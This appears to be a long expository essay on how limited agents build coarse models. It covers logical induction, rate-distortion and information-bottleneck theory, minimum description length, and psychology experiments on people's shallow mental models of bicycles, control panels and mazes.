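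*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience (2017)* describes logical induction, also known as Garrabrant induction, which uses an imaginary market to assign probabilities to statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 0.6. A "deductive process", in effect a theorem prover, gradually settles which statements are true. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell these shares. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time, a standard definition of reasonably fast, can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

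A trader doesn't have to trade in every share. One might bet only that the laptop will start. Another might use no information about laptops, but buy a share in "the laptop starts or the fan whines" and sell a share in "the laptop starts" whenever the first costs less than the second. This guarantees it a profit, and its trades push the prices towards consistency.

A much simpler market shows how traders gain and lose wealth. Suppose two traders have $50 each. One gives the laptop a 0.98 chance of starting, and the other gives it 0.5. Each trader spreads all its money over the two outcomes in proportion to its probabilities, so the price of a "starts" share is the average of 0.98 and 0.5, weighted by wealth, or 74 cents. If the laptop starts, the first trader has 50 × 0.98/0.74, or about $66, and the second has about $34. Bayes' rule would give the same proportions to two hypotheses that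 began with equal probabilities. Bayesian learning is therefore like a market in which every trader must bet on every question.

Suppose the first trader stays out of the market for the fan's pitch, so it neither gains nor loses when the pitch is low. After twenty mornings on which the laptop starts, it is about 700,000 times richer than the second trader, even if the second predicted the pitch perfectly. With equal probabilities filled in for the pitch, the same hypothesis lost to the same rival by 5,000 to 1.

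Kosoy's 2017 paper connects traders with sets of distributions, and replaces theorems with a stream of observations. Each partial hypothesis has gamblers who make only bets that are profitable on average under every distribution in its set. If the hypothesis is "the laptop starts with a probability of at least 0.98", a gambler buys "starts" shares whenever they cost less than 98 cents and otherwise does nothing. The forecaster sets its prices so that all the gamblers together can't make a net profit, which limits the profit any one of them can make. If the hypothesis is true, the price therefore can't stay well below 98 cents forever.

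### Traders as scientific theories

Traders resemble scientific theories more than Bayesian hypotheses do in several ways. The law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and physicists don't count that as a flaw. Theories about different subjects can all be true together, so their probabilities don't need to add up to one. Scientists also keep proposing new theories, whereas a Bayesian agent starts with all its hypotheses.

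The comparison is weaker for old evidence. A new trader earns nothing for explaining what happened before it joined the market, while a Bayesian hypothesis gets as much credit for old observations as for new ones. Scientists usually give a theory some credit for explaining known facts and more for a successful prediction, because someone may have designed the theory to fit the known facts. Likewise, a user who looks back over a bad week and decides that the J key sticks on humid days should wait for the next humid day before trusting her idea very much.

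Wealth is also a poor measure of truth. If a trader splits its money among ten copies of itself, each copy is as accurate as the original but has a tenth of its influence. A trader can also get rich by being right about one thing that all the others got wrong, even if it is usually less accurate than they are.

The starting wealth is arbitrary as well. A logical inductor can be built from any computable list of traders, and better theories don't have to start with more money. The starting wealth matters little for questions that come up often. If the trader that expected the laptop to start had begun with a thousandth of its rival's money, it would still have been 700 times richer after the twenty mornings. For a question that comes up only once or twice, such as whether the laptop will survive a fall, the starting wealth could determine the price.

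The computation required is a much larger obstacle. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes resources, it doesn't make decisions, and its guarantees concern the long run, with poor limits on how long that may be. It also has to keep running traders that have lost nearly all their money. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, describes a related kind of agent whose hypotheses bid for the right to choose its next action. A hypothesis that has run out of money can't win an auction, so the agent doesn't need to run it. A person with room for only a few hypotheses about her laptop similarly has to drop the ones that keep failing.

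## How much detail is worth its memory

An agent with little memory has to decide which hypotheses to keep and how detailed to make each one. More detail usually improves a prediction, but each extra bit often helps less than the one before. The merged states of Section 3 are at one end of this trade-off, because they allow no loss of accuracy. A model that accepts a small error can often use much less memory.

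### Saving memory by accepting errors

Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded along with the rest of information theory, gives the least memory needed to record something with a stated amount of error. The simplest case is a long series of fair coin tosses. An exact record takes one bit per toss. If a fraction *D* of the recorded tosses may be wrong, the minimum is

*R*(*D*) = 1 − *h*(*D*)

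bits per toss, where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *D*. Since *h*(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, someone who accepts 11 percent wrong tosses can halve the memory. Accepting 1 percent saves 8 percent.

A simple way to halve the memory is to record every other toss and guess the rest, which gets 25 percent of the tosses wrong. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) shows that no method that handles the tosses two at a time can do better. With one bit per pair, the record can correctly reproduce only two of the four possible pairs, so it must get at least one toss wrong in each of the other two.

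Longer blocks do better. Seven tosses have 128 possible patterns, and 16 of these can be chosen so that every other pattern differs from exactly one of them by a single toss. Engineers use the same 16 as an error-correcting code. Recording the nearest of the 16 takes four bits instead of seven. One pattern in eight is recorded exactly and the others have one wrong toss, so 12.5 percent of all tosses are wrong. Recording four tosses and guessing the other three would get 21 percent wrong. The theoretical minimum for this much memory is 8.8 percent, which only very long blocks approach.

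The formula comes from counting. Among the 2ⁿ patterns of *n* tosses, roughly 2 to the power *nh*(*D*) differ from a given pattern in at most a fraction *D* of places. If every pattern must be this close to some member of a set, the set needs at least 2 to the power *n*(1 − *h*(*D*)) members, and specifying one of them takes at least *n*(1 − *h*(*D*)) bits. Shannon proved that sets nearly this small exist when *n* is large.

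Even with this method, an atomic description of a laptop would take far too much memory. For a toy machine with one bit per atom and as many atoms as a laptop, the record would take about 8 × 10²¹ bits even if 49 percent of the recorded bits could be wrong, which is hardly better than guessing. That is 800,000 times Section 2's upper estimate for a human brain. Spreading the error evenly over the atoms wastes memory on facts that make no difference to the user. She has to choose which facts to keep, and a measure of error that treats all bits alike doesn't help her choose.

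### Keeping only what predicts

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) considered the main problem with rate–distortion theory to be that it doesn't determine which details matter. Their example was recorded speech. A transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave and preserves all the words, but it doesn't help someone recognise the speaker's voice. In their method, the user therefore specifies what the summary should predict.

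Let *X* be the past, *Y* the future that matters, and *T* a summary made from *X*. The information bottleneck looks for the way of making *T* that minimises

*I*(*X*;*T*) − β *I*(*T*;*Y*)

The first term is the number of bits of memory that the summary uses to store information about the past. In the second, *I*(*T*;*Y*) is the number of bits by which the summary reduces uncertainty about the future. The factor β is the number of bits of memory that the agent would use to gain one bit of prediction.

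A summary made from the past can't contain more information about the future than it contains about the past. If β is 1 or less, the predictive benefit of storing anything therefore never exceeds the memory penalty, and the agent loses nothing by putting all histories in a single class. As β rises, finer distinctions become worthwhile, and this class splits into two, then more.

The best rule assigns a history *x* to a class *t* with a probability proportional to

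Pr(*t*) × 2^(−β*D*)

Here *D* is the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting the future with the class instead of the history itself. Histories are assigned to classes partly at random when β is small, but when β is large, nearly every history goes to the class that predicts its future best.

In *Structure or Noise?*, Still and Crutchfield (2007) tried this on the process that Section 3 described as a box with a lamp and a hidden switch. Tracking the box exactly takes infinitely many states. They simplified the task to predicting the next two seconds from the last five, for which six classes are enough.

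| Classes | Memory (bits) | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.46 | None |
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5 percent |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2 percent |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9 percent |
| 1 | 0 | All of it |

The two-class model stores only whether the lamp was dark in the last second, but it captures 91 percent of the available predictive information. Even the complete five-second history reduces uncertainty about the next two seconds by only 0.14 bits. A second class is worth its memory if β is above about 6, and a third only if β is above about 60. Still and Crutchfield judged the three-class model a good compromise because smaller models lose noticeably more predictive information.

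For other processes, partial memory gives no more prediction per bit than complete memory. Still, Crutchfield and Ellison's *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) gives the example of a pattern that repeats two 0s and two 1s forever. Each bit of memory about the position in the cycle gives exactly one bit of prediction, up to two bits. An agent with β above 1 should therefore track the position completely, and one with β below 1 should ignore it.

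Still and colleagues also proved that the bottleneck finds the causal states as the penalty on memory, 1/β, falls towards zero. In this limit, any loss of accuracy outweighs the memory it saves, so histories with different futures go into different states. Histories with the same future still share a state, because even a small penalty rules out memory that doesn't improve accuracy. With no penalty, a model of Section 3's box that also tracked its thousand useless switches would score as well as the smallest one.

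### The energy cost of useless memory

Memory that doesn't predict can also waste energy. In *The thermodynamics of prediction*, Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012) studied any small system that responds to a changing signal, such as a molecule in a cell that responds to its surroundings. The system's state contains some information about the present signal, *I*(mem), and usually less about the next one, *I*(pred). With both in bits, the average energy lost when the signal changes is exactly

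*kT* ln 2 × (*I*(mem) − *I*(pred))

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. The signal does work on the system, which changes the system's average energy by the same amount. But the state now matches the signal less well than before, and this mismatch reduces the work that anyone could get back out. The system may lose more energy as it settles into its new state, so over a whole series of changes the total loss is at least the sum of these amounts.

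Suppose the signal is either high or low and the system copies it almost perfectly. If the signal is a fresh coin toss each time, the copy contains one bit of information about the present signal and none about the next, so each change wastes *kT* ln 2. If the signal stays the same nine times out of ten, the copy contains 0.53 bits about the next signal, and the waste falls by about half.

The result depends on several assumptions:

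- The system starts in thermal equilibrium and stays in contact with surroundings at one temperature.
- Its next state depends only on its present state and the present signal.
- The system doesn't influence the signal.

*Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the derivation also assumes that the system's free energy, roughly its capacity to do work, falls as the system settles. This need not be true of a molecule with its own fuel supply.

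Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that the bound is tight in simple models when the signal changes very slowly, meaning that the useless information accounts for all of the lost energy. When the signal changes faster, it accounts for only part.

This matters for molecular machines but not for laptops. At room temperature *kT* ln 2 is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a terabyte of useless memory would waste about 20 billionths of a joule each time the signal changed. The bound covers only information about the present signal in a system that is responding to it. It sets no minimum energy loss for old photographs on a drive in a drawer, though they still take up storage space.

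### When another parameter pays for itself

The bottleneck calculations assume the agent knows the true probabilities. A real user has only a limited record, and dividing it more finely will always seem to improve her predictions, because she can fit a separate number to every chance variation in it. Minimum description length deals with this by also counting the bits needed to write down the hypothesis. It compares hypotheses by the total length of a two-part code, in which the first part states the regularities and the second gives the detail needed to recover the record exactly.

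Suppose the user has recorded 1,000 presses of a J key that sometimes sticks, and already has a diary of the weather and times. The key failed 100 times, 60 times in 200 presses on humid days and 40 times in 800 presses on dry days. On the dry days, it failed 24 times in 400 morning presses and 16 times in 400 afternoon presses. Writing a failure rate to the nearest percent takes 7 bits, and listing which of *n* presses failed takes about *n* × *h*(failure rate) bits.

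| Hypothesis | Regularities (bits) | Remaining detail (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each press works or fails like a coin toss | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One failure rate | 7 | 469 | 476 |
| One rate for humid days, one for dry | 14 | 405 | 419 |
| Humid days, dry mornings, dry afternoons | 21 | 404 | 425 |

The second rate takes 7 bits to store and saves 64, so she should include it. The third also takes 7 bits but saves only about 1, so she should leave it out. If she kept records for ten times as long and the proportions stayed the same, the third rate would save 12 bits and be worth including. A longer record can therefore justify a more detailed model.

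She should also count the bits needed to name the distinction. Picking humidity from a list of 16 influences takes 4 bits, and picking it from a million would take 20. This makes it harder to justify a pattern she found only by trying a huge number of distinctions, but including humidity would still save more bits than it uses.

A total of this kind gives both parts equal weight. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) multiplies the length of the model by a factor λ, which is higher for people who care more about a model they can store, use and explain to others. If λ were 10, each failure rate would add 70 bits to the total, and the user would do better with a single rate. The paper calls the opposite extreme "opaque understanding", where a vast model predicts well but nobody can easily store it or pass it on.

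### Counting only the regularities

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd defined something's effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities, which is the first part of such a code. In the J-key example, this is the 14 bits for the two failure rates, plus a few words to explain what they mean. The other 405 bits are excluded because they describe accidents.

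A litre of helium at room temperature has an entropy of about 5 × 10²³ bits. But the phrase "a litre of helium at room temperature and normal pressure", together with some physics, describes all its regularities. The atoms are otherwise arranged as randomly as those conditions allow, so the gas has a low effective complexity. A flawless crystal also has a low effective complexity, because it has few regularities to describe and little randomness.

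The total length of the two parts alone doesn't determine which details are regularities. The user could move all 405 bits into her theory by declaring that the key had to fail on exactly those presses. The total would stay the same, but the theory would be 30 times longer. According to *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019), Gell-Mann and Lloyd therefore preferred the model with the smallest total and, if several tied, the one with the shortest theory.

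Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) made the definition precise in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, and proved that random strings of 0s and 1s are simple in this sense. Gell-Mann and Lloyd had worried that too many other things would be simple too. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) quotes their warning: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" Ay and colleagues showed that some strings are exceptions, with an effective complexity close to their full length. But computing one from a short description would take an astronomically long time, so ordinary processes are unlikely to produce them.

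Gell-Mann and Lloyd's remedy was to let the observer require that certain features count as regularities. A laptop's owner would include the files on the drive. A second-hand buyer who planned to erase the drive could treat the same files as accidents, and would get a much lower effective complexity for the same laptop.

### Why a few numbers are often enough

The information bottleneck reduces the number of states that a model must track. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this from compressing a model's parameters, which are the fixed numbers in its rules, such as the J key's failure rates. Many scientific models have dozens of parameters, but their predictions depend on only a few combinations of them.

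In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues used a particle that hops along a line as one example. At each step it stays put or moves one, two or three places in either direction, and seven parameters give the probabilities of these outcomes. The researchers calculated how easily someone who saw only where such particles ended up could detect a small change in each combination of the parameters.

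After one step, every parameter matters equally, because all seven probabilities can be estimated directly from the particles' positions. After many steps, three combinations of parameters matter most: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread out. The influence of the other combinations keeps shrinking with each step.

Two rules show the effect. Under the first, the particle always moves one place, left or right with equal chance. Under the second, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves two places, left or right with equal chance. After one step, the chance that it is at its starting point is 0 under the first rule and 75 percent under the second. But the particle has no average drift under either rule, and its possible positions spread out at the same rate. After 100 steps, the chance that it is within ten places of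 its starting point is 72.9 percent under the first rule and 73.0 percent under the second.

Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a grid of 64 by 64 tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. Thirteen parameters described an outside magnetic field and the forces between nearby magnets. They set the grid at its critical temperature, where large patches of aligned magnets form and break up. Many parameters had a noticeable effect when they observed every magnet, but as they observed fewer and more widely spaced magnets, only two combinations of parameters, the field and the temperature's distance from its critical value, kept most of their influence.

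They also report the same sort of hierarchy in models from other fields, including systems biology. Each successive combination is less important than the last by a roughly constant factor, and the least important ones they show would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data to measure as the most important. An agent can get these badly wrong, or leave them out, without visibly harming its predictions.

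This depends on what the agent observes. The hierarchy appeared in the hopping and magnet models only when the observations were coarse, and an experiment designed to measure each parameter separately may not show one. Many fields also lack a clear gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations, so nobody has a systematic way to derive the smaller model in those fields.

For a laptop, the result is more useful for predicting heat than for predicting letters. The letters are predictable because engineers suppress small differences (Section 5), while heat spreads smoothly through the case without anyone designing it to. Heat spreads in much the same way as the hopping particles, so someone who wants to predict how quickly the case warms up needs a few measured properties of each material, such as how well it conducts heat, and can ignore how its atoms interact.

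### Different models for different questions

In the information bottleneck, changing *Y* changes which details are worth keeping. Three people who work with the same laptop may therefore need quite different models of it:

| Person | Typical question | What the model keeps | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What will appear if I press J? | The open program, caps lock, any key that sticks | Circuits and voltages |
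| Repairer | Which part should I replace? | Parts, connectors, test voltages, symptoms | The text of documents, single transistors |
| Chip designer | Will this signal settle before the clock ticks? | Transistor sizes, wire lengths, delays, temperature | The keyboard, the hinge, most of the software |

The designer's model is much larger than the user's but doesn't contain it. It could predict the timing of a signal to within picoseconds and still leave out whether caps lock is on. The three models can't be ranked on a single scale from coarse to fine. Liu and Zhang note that several coarse-grainings may be equally good even when people agree on the question and on how to score the answers.

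Choosing an action often requires less detail than predicting everything in view. A laptop's battery indicator shows one of 101 values, from 0 to 100 percent, so a model that predicts it exactly has to track nearly seven bits. If the user plugs the laptop in whenever the charge falls below 20 percent, she needs only one bit to decide.

A model can also predict every observation and still be inadequate for choosing an action. A laptop may look the same to its owner in use whether or not its drive is encrypted, but leaving it in an unlocked car is much riskier if the drive is unencrypted, because a thief could read the data. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the general rule that two situations can give identical predictions for all future observations and still differ in the value of the available actions, so a model used to choose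 actions must also keep the distinctions that affect those values.

The same paper distinguishes predicting what will happen from predicting what would happen if the agent intervened. A user who has only watched her laptop may learn that typed letters appear late when the fan is loud, and predict the lag well from the noise. But if she stops the fan to cure the lag, the laptop will get hotter and probably slower. To predict what an action will do, she needs records of someone taking it, or some knowledge of what causes what.

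Kim presents these points as consequences of established theory and doesn't report new experiments. The exact probability of every hidden condition the world might be in is a sufficient state for both prediction and action, provided the agent also knows how the world changes, what it will observe and what it values. At the level of atoms, that state is the complete list of possibilities that Section 1 ruled out.

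### Noticing that a model is too coarse

An agent can find out that its model lacks something useful without knowing the full detail. Still and Crutchfield measure the predictive information a model loses by *I*(*X*;*Y*|*T*), the information that the past *X* gives about the future *Y* beyond what the summary *T* gives. This is zero for an exact model. If anything the agent has recorded helps predict the model's remaining errors, the model is too coarse in that respect.

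Suppose the user assumes that the J key fails on 10 percent of presses, whatever the weather. Over 1,000 presses she expects 100 failures, which is exactly how many there were. But she would have expected about 20 failures on humid days, give or take 4, and there were 60. On dry days she would have expected 80, and there were 40. Her errors therefore correlate with humidity, which her model leaves out. She could not have learned this from the overall failure rate, because the errors on humid and dry days cancel.

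She should then add humidity to her model of the J key and change nothing else. This takes one extra failure rate, or 7 bits. Giving all 26 letter keys a separate rate for humid days would take 182 bits, and if the other keys work equally well in all weathers, 25 of the new rates would save no memory. On dry days, the 24 morning failures and 16 afternoon failures are each about one standard deviation from the 20 she would expect, so she has no good reason to divide the record further.

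Sometimes she hasn't recorded the missing variable, but the errors may still correlate with each other. If a failure on one press makes a failure on the next more likely, something that persists between presses must be affecting the key. She can add a state called "sticking at the moment" before she knows whether the cause is a crumb or a worn switch. If she later finds a crumb, she can replace the label with something more specific.

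Refining one part of a model can require refining other parts. On the rewired machine of Section 4, separating the two red states meant separating the two green ones as well. The user has a milder version of this problem. Her new model predicts today's failures better, but to forecast next week's she now has to predict the humidity too. She can limit the extra work by using a rough probability of humid weather and accepting some of the old error.

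Whether she should refine the model depends on what she uses it for. Adding humidity shortens the record by 57 bits, even after counting the bits needed to store the extra rate, so it is worth including if she wants to predict the failures. But if she already checks the screen after every J and retypes any that are missing, she will do the same whatever the humidity, and the single failure rate is enough.

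## Experiments on what people know about the devices they use

Most people who use zips and bicycles can't explain in detail how these devices work, though many believe they can. Psychologists have measured both their knowledge and their overconfidence. In one series of experiments, psychologists taught some people how a device worked inside and compared them with people who knew only which controls to use.

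### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) summarises their method. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, they rated their understanding lower. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than that of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as how to cook pasta).

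The first group had only 16 Yale graduate students, but studies with larger samples have also found the effect. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested 48 children in each of three grades and found the illusion for devices among second and fourth graders. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

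The cause of the drop in ratings is less clear. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain a zip also gave themselves lower ratings for understanding how snow forms. Thinking about zips doesn't reveal gaps in what people know about snow, so at least part of the drop probably comes from a general loss of confidence or a stricter idea of what counts as understanding. The usual explanation, that trying to explain something shows people the gaps in what they know about it, also seems partly right. In related experiments, ratings fell further when people had overrated the explanation they went on to write, but only for the items they had explained.

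Some participants may also have misunderstood the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. She wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Likewise, a laptop user who rates herself highly may be thinking of how well she can operate the machine. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, found that people rated themselves more accurately when the instructions directed them to the mechanism.

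These criticisms concern people's confidence. They don't suggest that people know more about mechanisms than their explanations show.

### Drawing a bicycle

Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, tested what people actually know about bicycles. She gave them a sketch of a bicycle without its pedals, its chain and part of its frame, and asked them to draw the missing parts. To tell ignorance from poor drawing, she then asked them to pick the correct position of each part from four pictures. She counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a bicycle, such as a bar joining the two wheels, which would make steering impossible, or a chain around both wheels.

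| Group | People | Made an error in drawing | Made an error in choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44 percent | 40 percent |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60 percent | 55 percent |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9 percent | 13 percent |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in front of them | 58 | 16 percent | 12 percent |

Lawson attributes the higher error rate in the second group mostly to its larger share of women, who made more errors than men in each of the first three groups. People's ratings of their own knowledge changed little after the test. On a seven-point scale, the average fell from 4.6 to 4.5 in the first group and from 4.2 to 4.0 in the second.

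People don't seem to learn where the chain goes by riding a bicycle. Thirty of the 175 people in the first two groups cycled at least once a month, and their results were similar to everyone else's. The experts came largely from cycling organisations, so their accuracy may come more from an interest in bicycles than from riding them. Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990), in *Understanding wheel dynamics*, found that even bicycle racers and physics teachers misunderstood how wheels move in much the same way as undergraduates did.

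People made these errors even though they had enough memory to store the right answers. Choosing one picture from four takes two bits, so the answers to all three questions would fit in six. Anyone can store six bits, and the experts had evidently done so. People's models of bicycles are therefore much smaller than the limits of memory require.

The last row of the table suggests why. A rider needs to know where the pedals are only when the bicycle is in front of her, and then she can look. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) adds that people rely on one another, combining a rough idea of how something works with some ability to judge who knows the rest. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that this reliance contributes to the illusion, because people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

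*Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that differences in how well people's memory performs under mental load predict how strongly they show the illusion. But this correlation can't establish that a shortage of memory keeps their models small.

### Learning what is inside a control panel

People have years of experience with bicycles, so it is hard to find out what effect a better mental model would have. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, used an unfamiliar device to control what each person knew about it. The device was a panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four indicator lights, and each person had to make one of the lights flash.

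Half of the 40 participants first learned how the panel supposedly worked. They read that it controlled a weapon on the *Starship Enterprise* and studied a diagram of its parts. In the diagram, power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, a selector connected one accumulator to the weapon, and a button fired it. The other participants learned nothing about how the panel worked. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for a working panel and eight for faults.

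| Measure | Learned the diagram | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct immediately after training | 82 percent | 70 percent |
| Correct a week later | 78 percent | 71 percent |
| Used a short cut a week later, where there was one | 48 percent | 16 percent |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

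Learning the diagram took participants an average of 1,141 seconds and saved them about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At that rate, they would have needed about 15 procedures to make up the time they spent learning.

The diagram helped a little with routine operation. A week later, the group that had learned it was right 98 percent of the time when the panel was working, compared with 91 percent for the other group. When there was a fault, the figures were 59 and 51 percent, so the advantage was about the same.

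The difference was greater for shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some of the procedures wasteful. In one, people had to set the selector and press the firing button even when an unlit indicator already showed that the booster had failed. Someone who knew the diagram could see that no power would reach the weapon, and so could skip those steps.

But people didn't always use what they knew. In one fault, the main accumulator's light was on but the weapon wouldn't fire, so the weapon must have failed and trying the second accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. Knowing the diagram could even do harm. Failing to press the firing button made up 28 percent of the informed group's errors, but only 5 percent of the other group's.

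In a second experiment, ten new participants had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five who knew the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, using a procedure that needs 7. Four of the others found a procedure that needs only 5 actions, but it took them an average of 26. When faults appeared, the informed group averaged 9.2 actions per fault on the first run and the other group 23.1. By the third run, however, the uninformed group had learned enough by trial and error to handle those faults in an average of 8.2 actions, about the same as the informed group's 8.4 on its second run.

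In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) studied which part of the knowledge was useful. He gave 30 people different information about the panel and counted how many actions they needed in each situation.

| What people learned | Average number of actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside | 24.3 |
| The story and the weapon's imaginary physics, but nothing about the controls | 17.7 |
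| How the controls and lights connect to the parts, without the story | 6.3 |
| How the controls and lights connect to the parts, with the story | 6.3 |

The effect of the story was not statistically significant, although with only five people in each of the first two groups, Kieras could easily have missed a modest effect. The effect of knowing the connections was much larger. He also wrote a program that could work out the procedures using only those connections and the rule that power flows along them. The number of inferences the program made before each action helped predict how long people would pause before that action.

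The useful model of the device's internal parts was a coarse-grained hypothesis. It omitted how an accumulator stores power. It needed only four bits to represent the possible faults, with one bit for whether each part was working.

Knowing how a device works inside therefore helps mainly when a person has to work out what to do, as in a new situation or a repair. It helps much less once she knows a procedure that works. A laptop user can type for years without knowing how her keyboard connects to the rest of the machine. But if the J key stops working, it helps to know that a plug-in keyboard bypasses the built-in one. If J works on the plug-in keyboard, she can conclude, without knowing anything about transistors, that the fault is probably in the built-in keyboard or its connection.

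### Leaving obstacles out of a maze

People also simplify things that are in full view. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had participants move a dot through mazes with several obstacles and then report how aware they had been of each one. In other versions, Ho and colleagues tested how well participants remembered the obstacles, or hid the obstacles and recorded which ones participants chose to uncover.

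Their theory is that a person plans with a simplified maze, or construal, that includes only some of the obstacles. The value of a construal *c* is

*V*(*c*) = *U*(π*c*) − *C*(*c*)

where π*c* is the plan she makes using the construal, *U* is how well that plan works in the real maze, and *C* is the number of obstacles she has included. This is the same kind of trade-off between detail and memory as in the information bottleneck, with the usefulness of a plan in place of bits of prediction.

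Suppose a maze has two obstacles. One blocks the direct route, and the best way around it takes 14 steps. Someone who ignored it would have to turn back and would need 20. The other obstacle is in a far corner and affects nothing. If each step and each included obstacle costs one point, the four construals have these values:

| Obstacles included | Steps | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | −20 |
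| The blocking one | 14 | −15 |
| The corner one | 20 | −21 |
| Both | 14 | −16 |

She should therefore include only the obstacle that blocks her way. People's reports broadly matched such predictions. They were more aware of the obstacles that the theory included, and remembered them better. This was true even in mazes where an important obstacle was some distance from the best route, so people weren't just noticing whatever they passed.

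The theory predicts which construal people end up with, but it can't easily explain how they find it. A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible construals. Comparing them by making a plan with each one would take far more work than planning once with the whole maze.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a less demanding method. A person starts simulating what will happen in very little detail, and the simulation guides where she looks next. If she sees an object that could affect the outcome, she adds it to the simulation and continues. In the maze, she would imagine moving towards the goal and add an obstacle only when her imagined path came near it. Chen and colleagues report that their model makes useful predictions while representing only a small subset of the objects.

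This works when a person can look for missing details as she needs them. It would work better for the bicycle, whose chain and pedals are visible, than for a laptop, whose user can see almost nothing of what happens inside.

Neither theory specifies which limit makes people simplify. Chen and colleagues assume that people cannot simulate a complex scene in full. Ho and colleagues assign a penalty to each obstacle, but that penalty could represent memory, attention or planning time. Someone with unlimited memory and little time would also leave out the obstacle in the corner. One way to separate these explanations would be to vary planning time while keeping the maze in view, and then to hide the maze but give people unlimited time.
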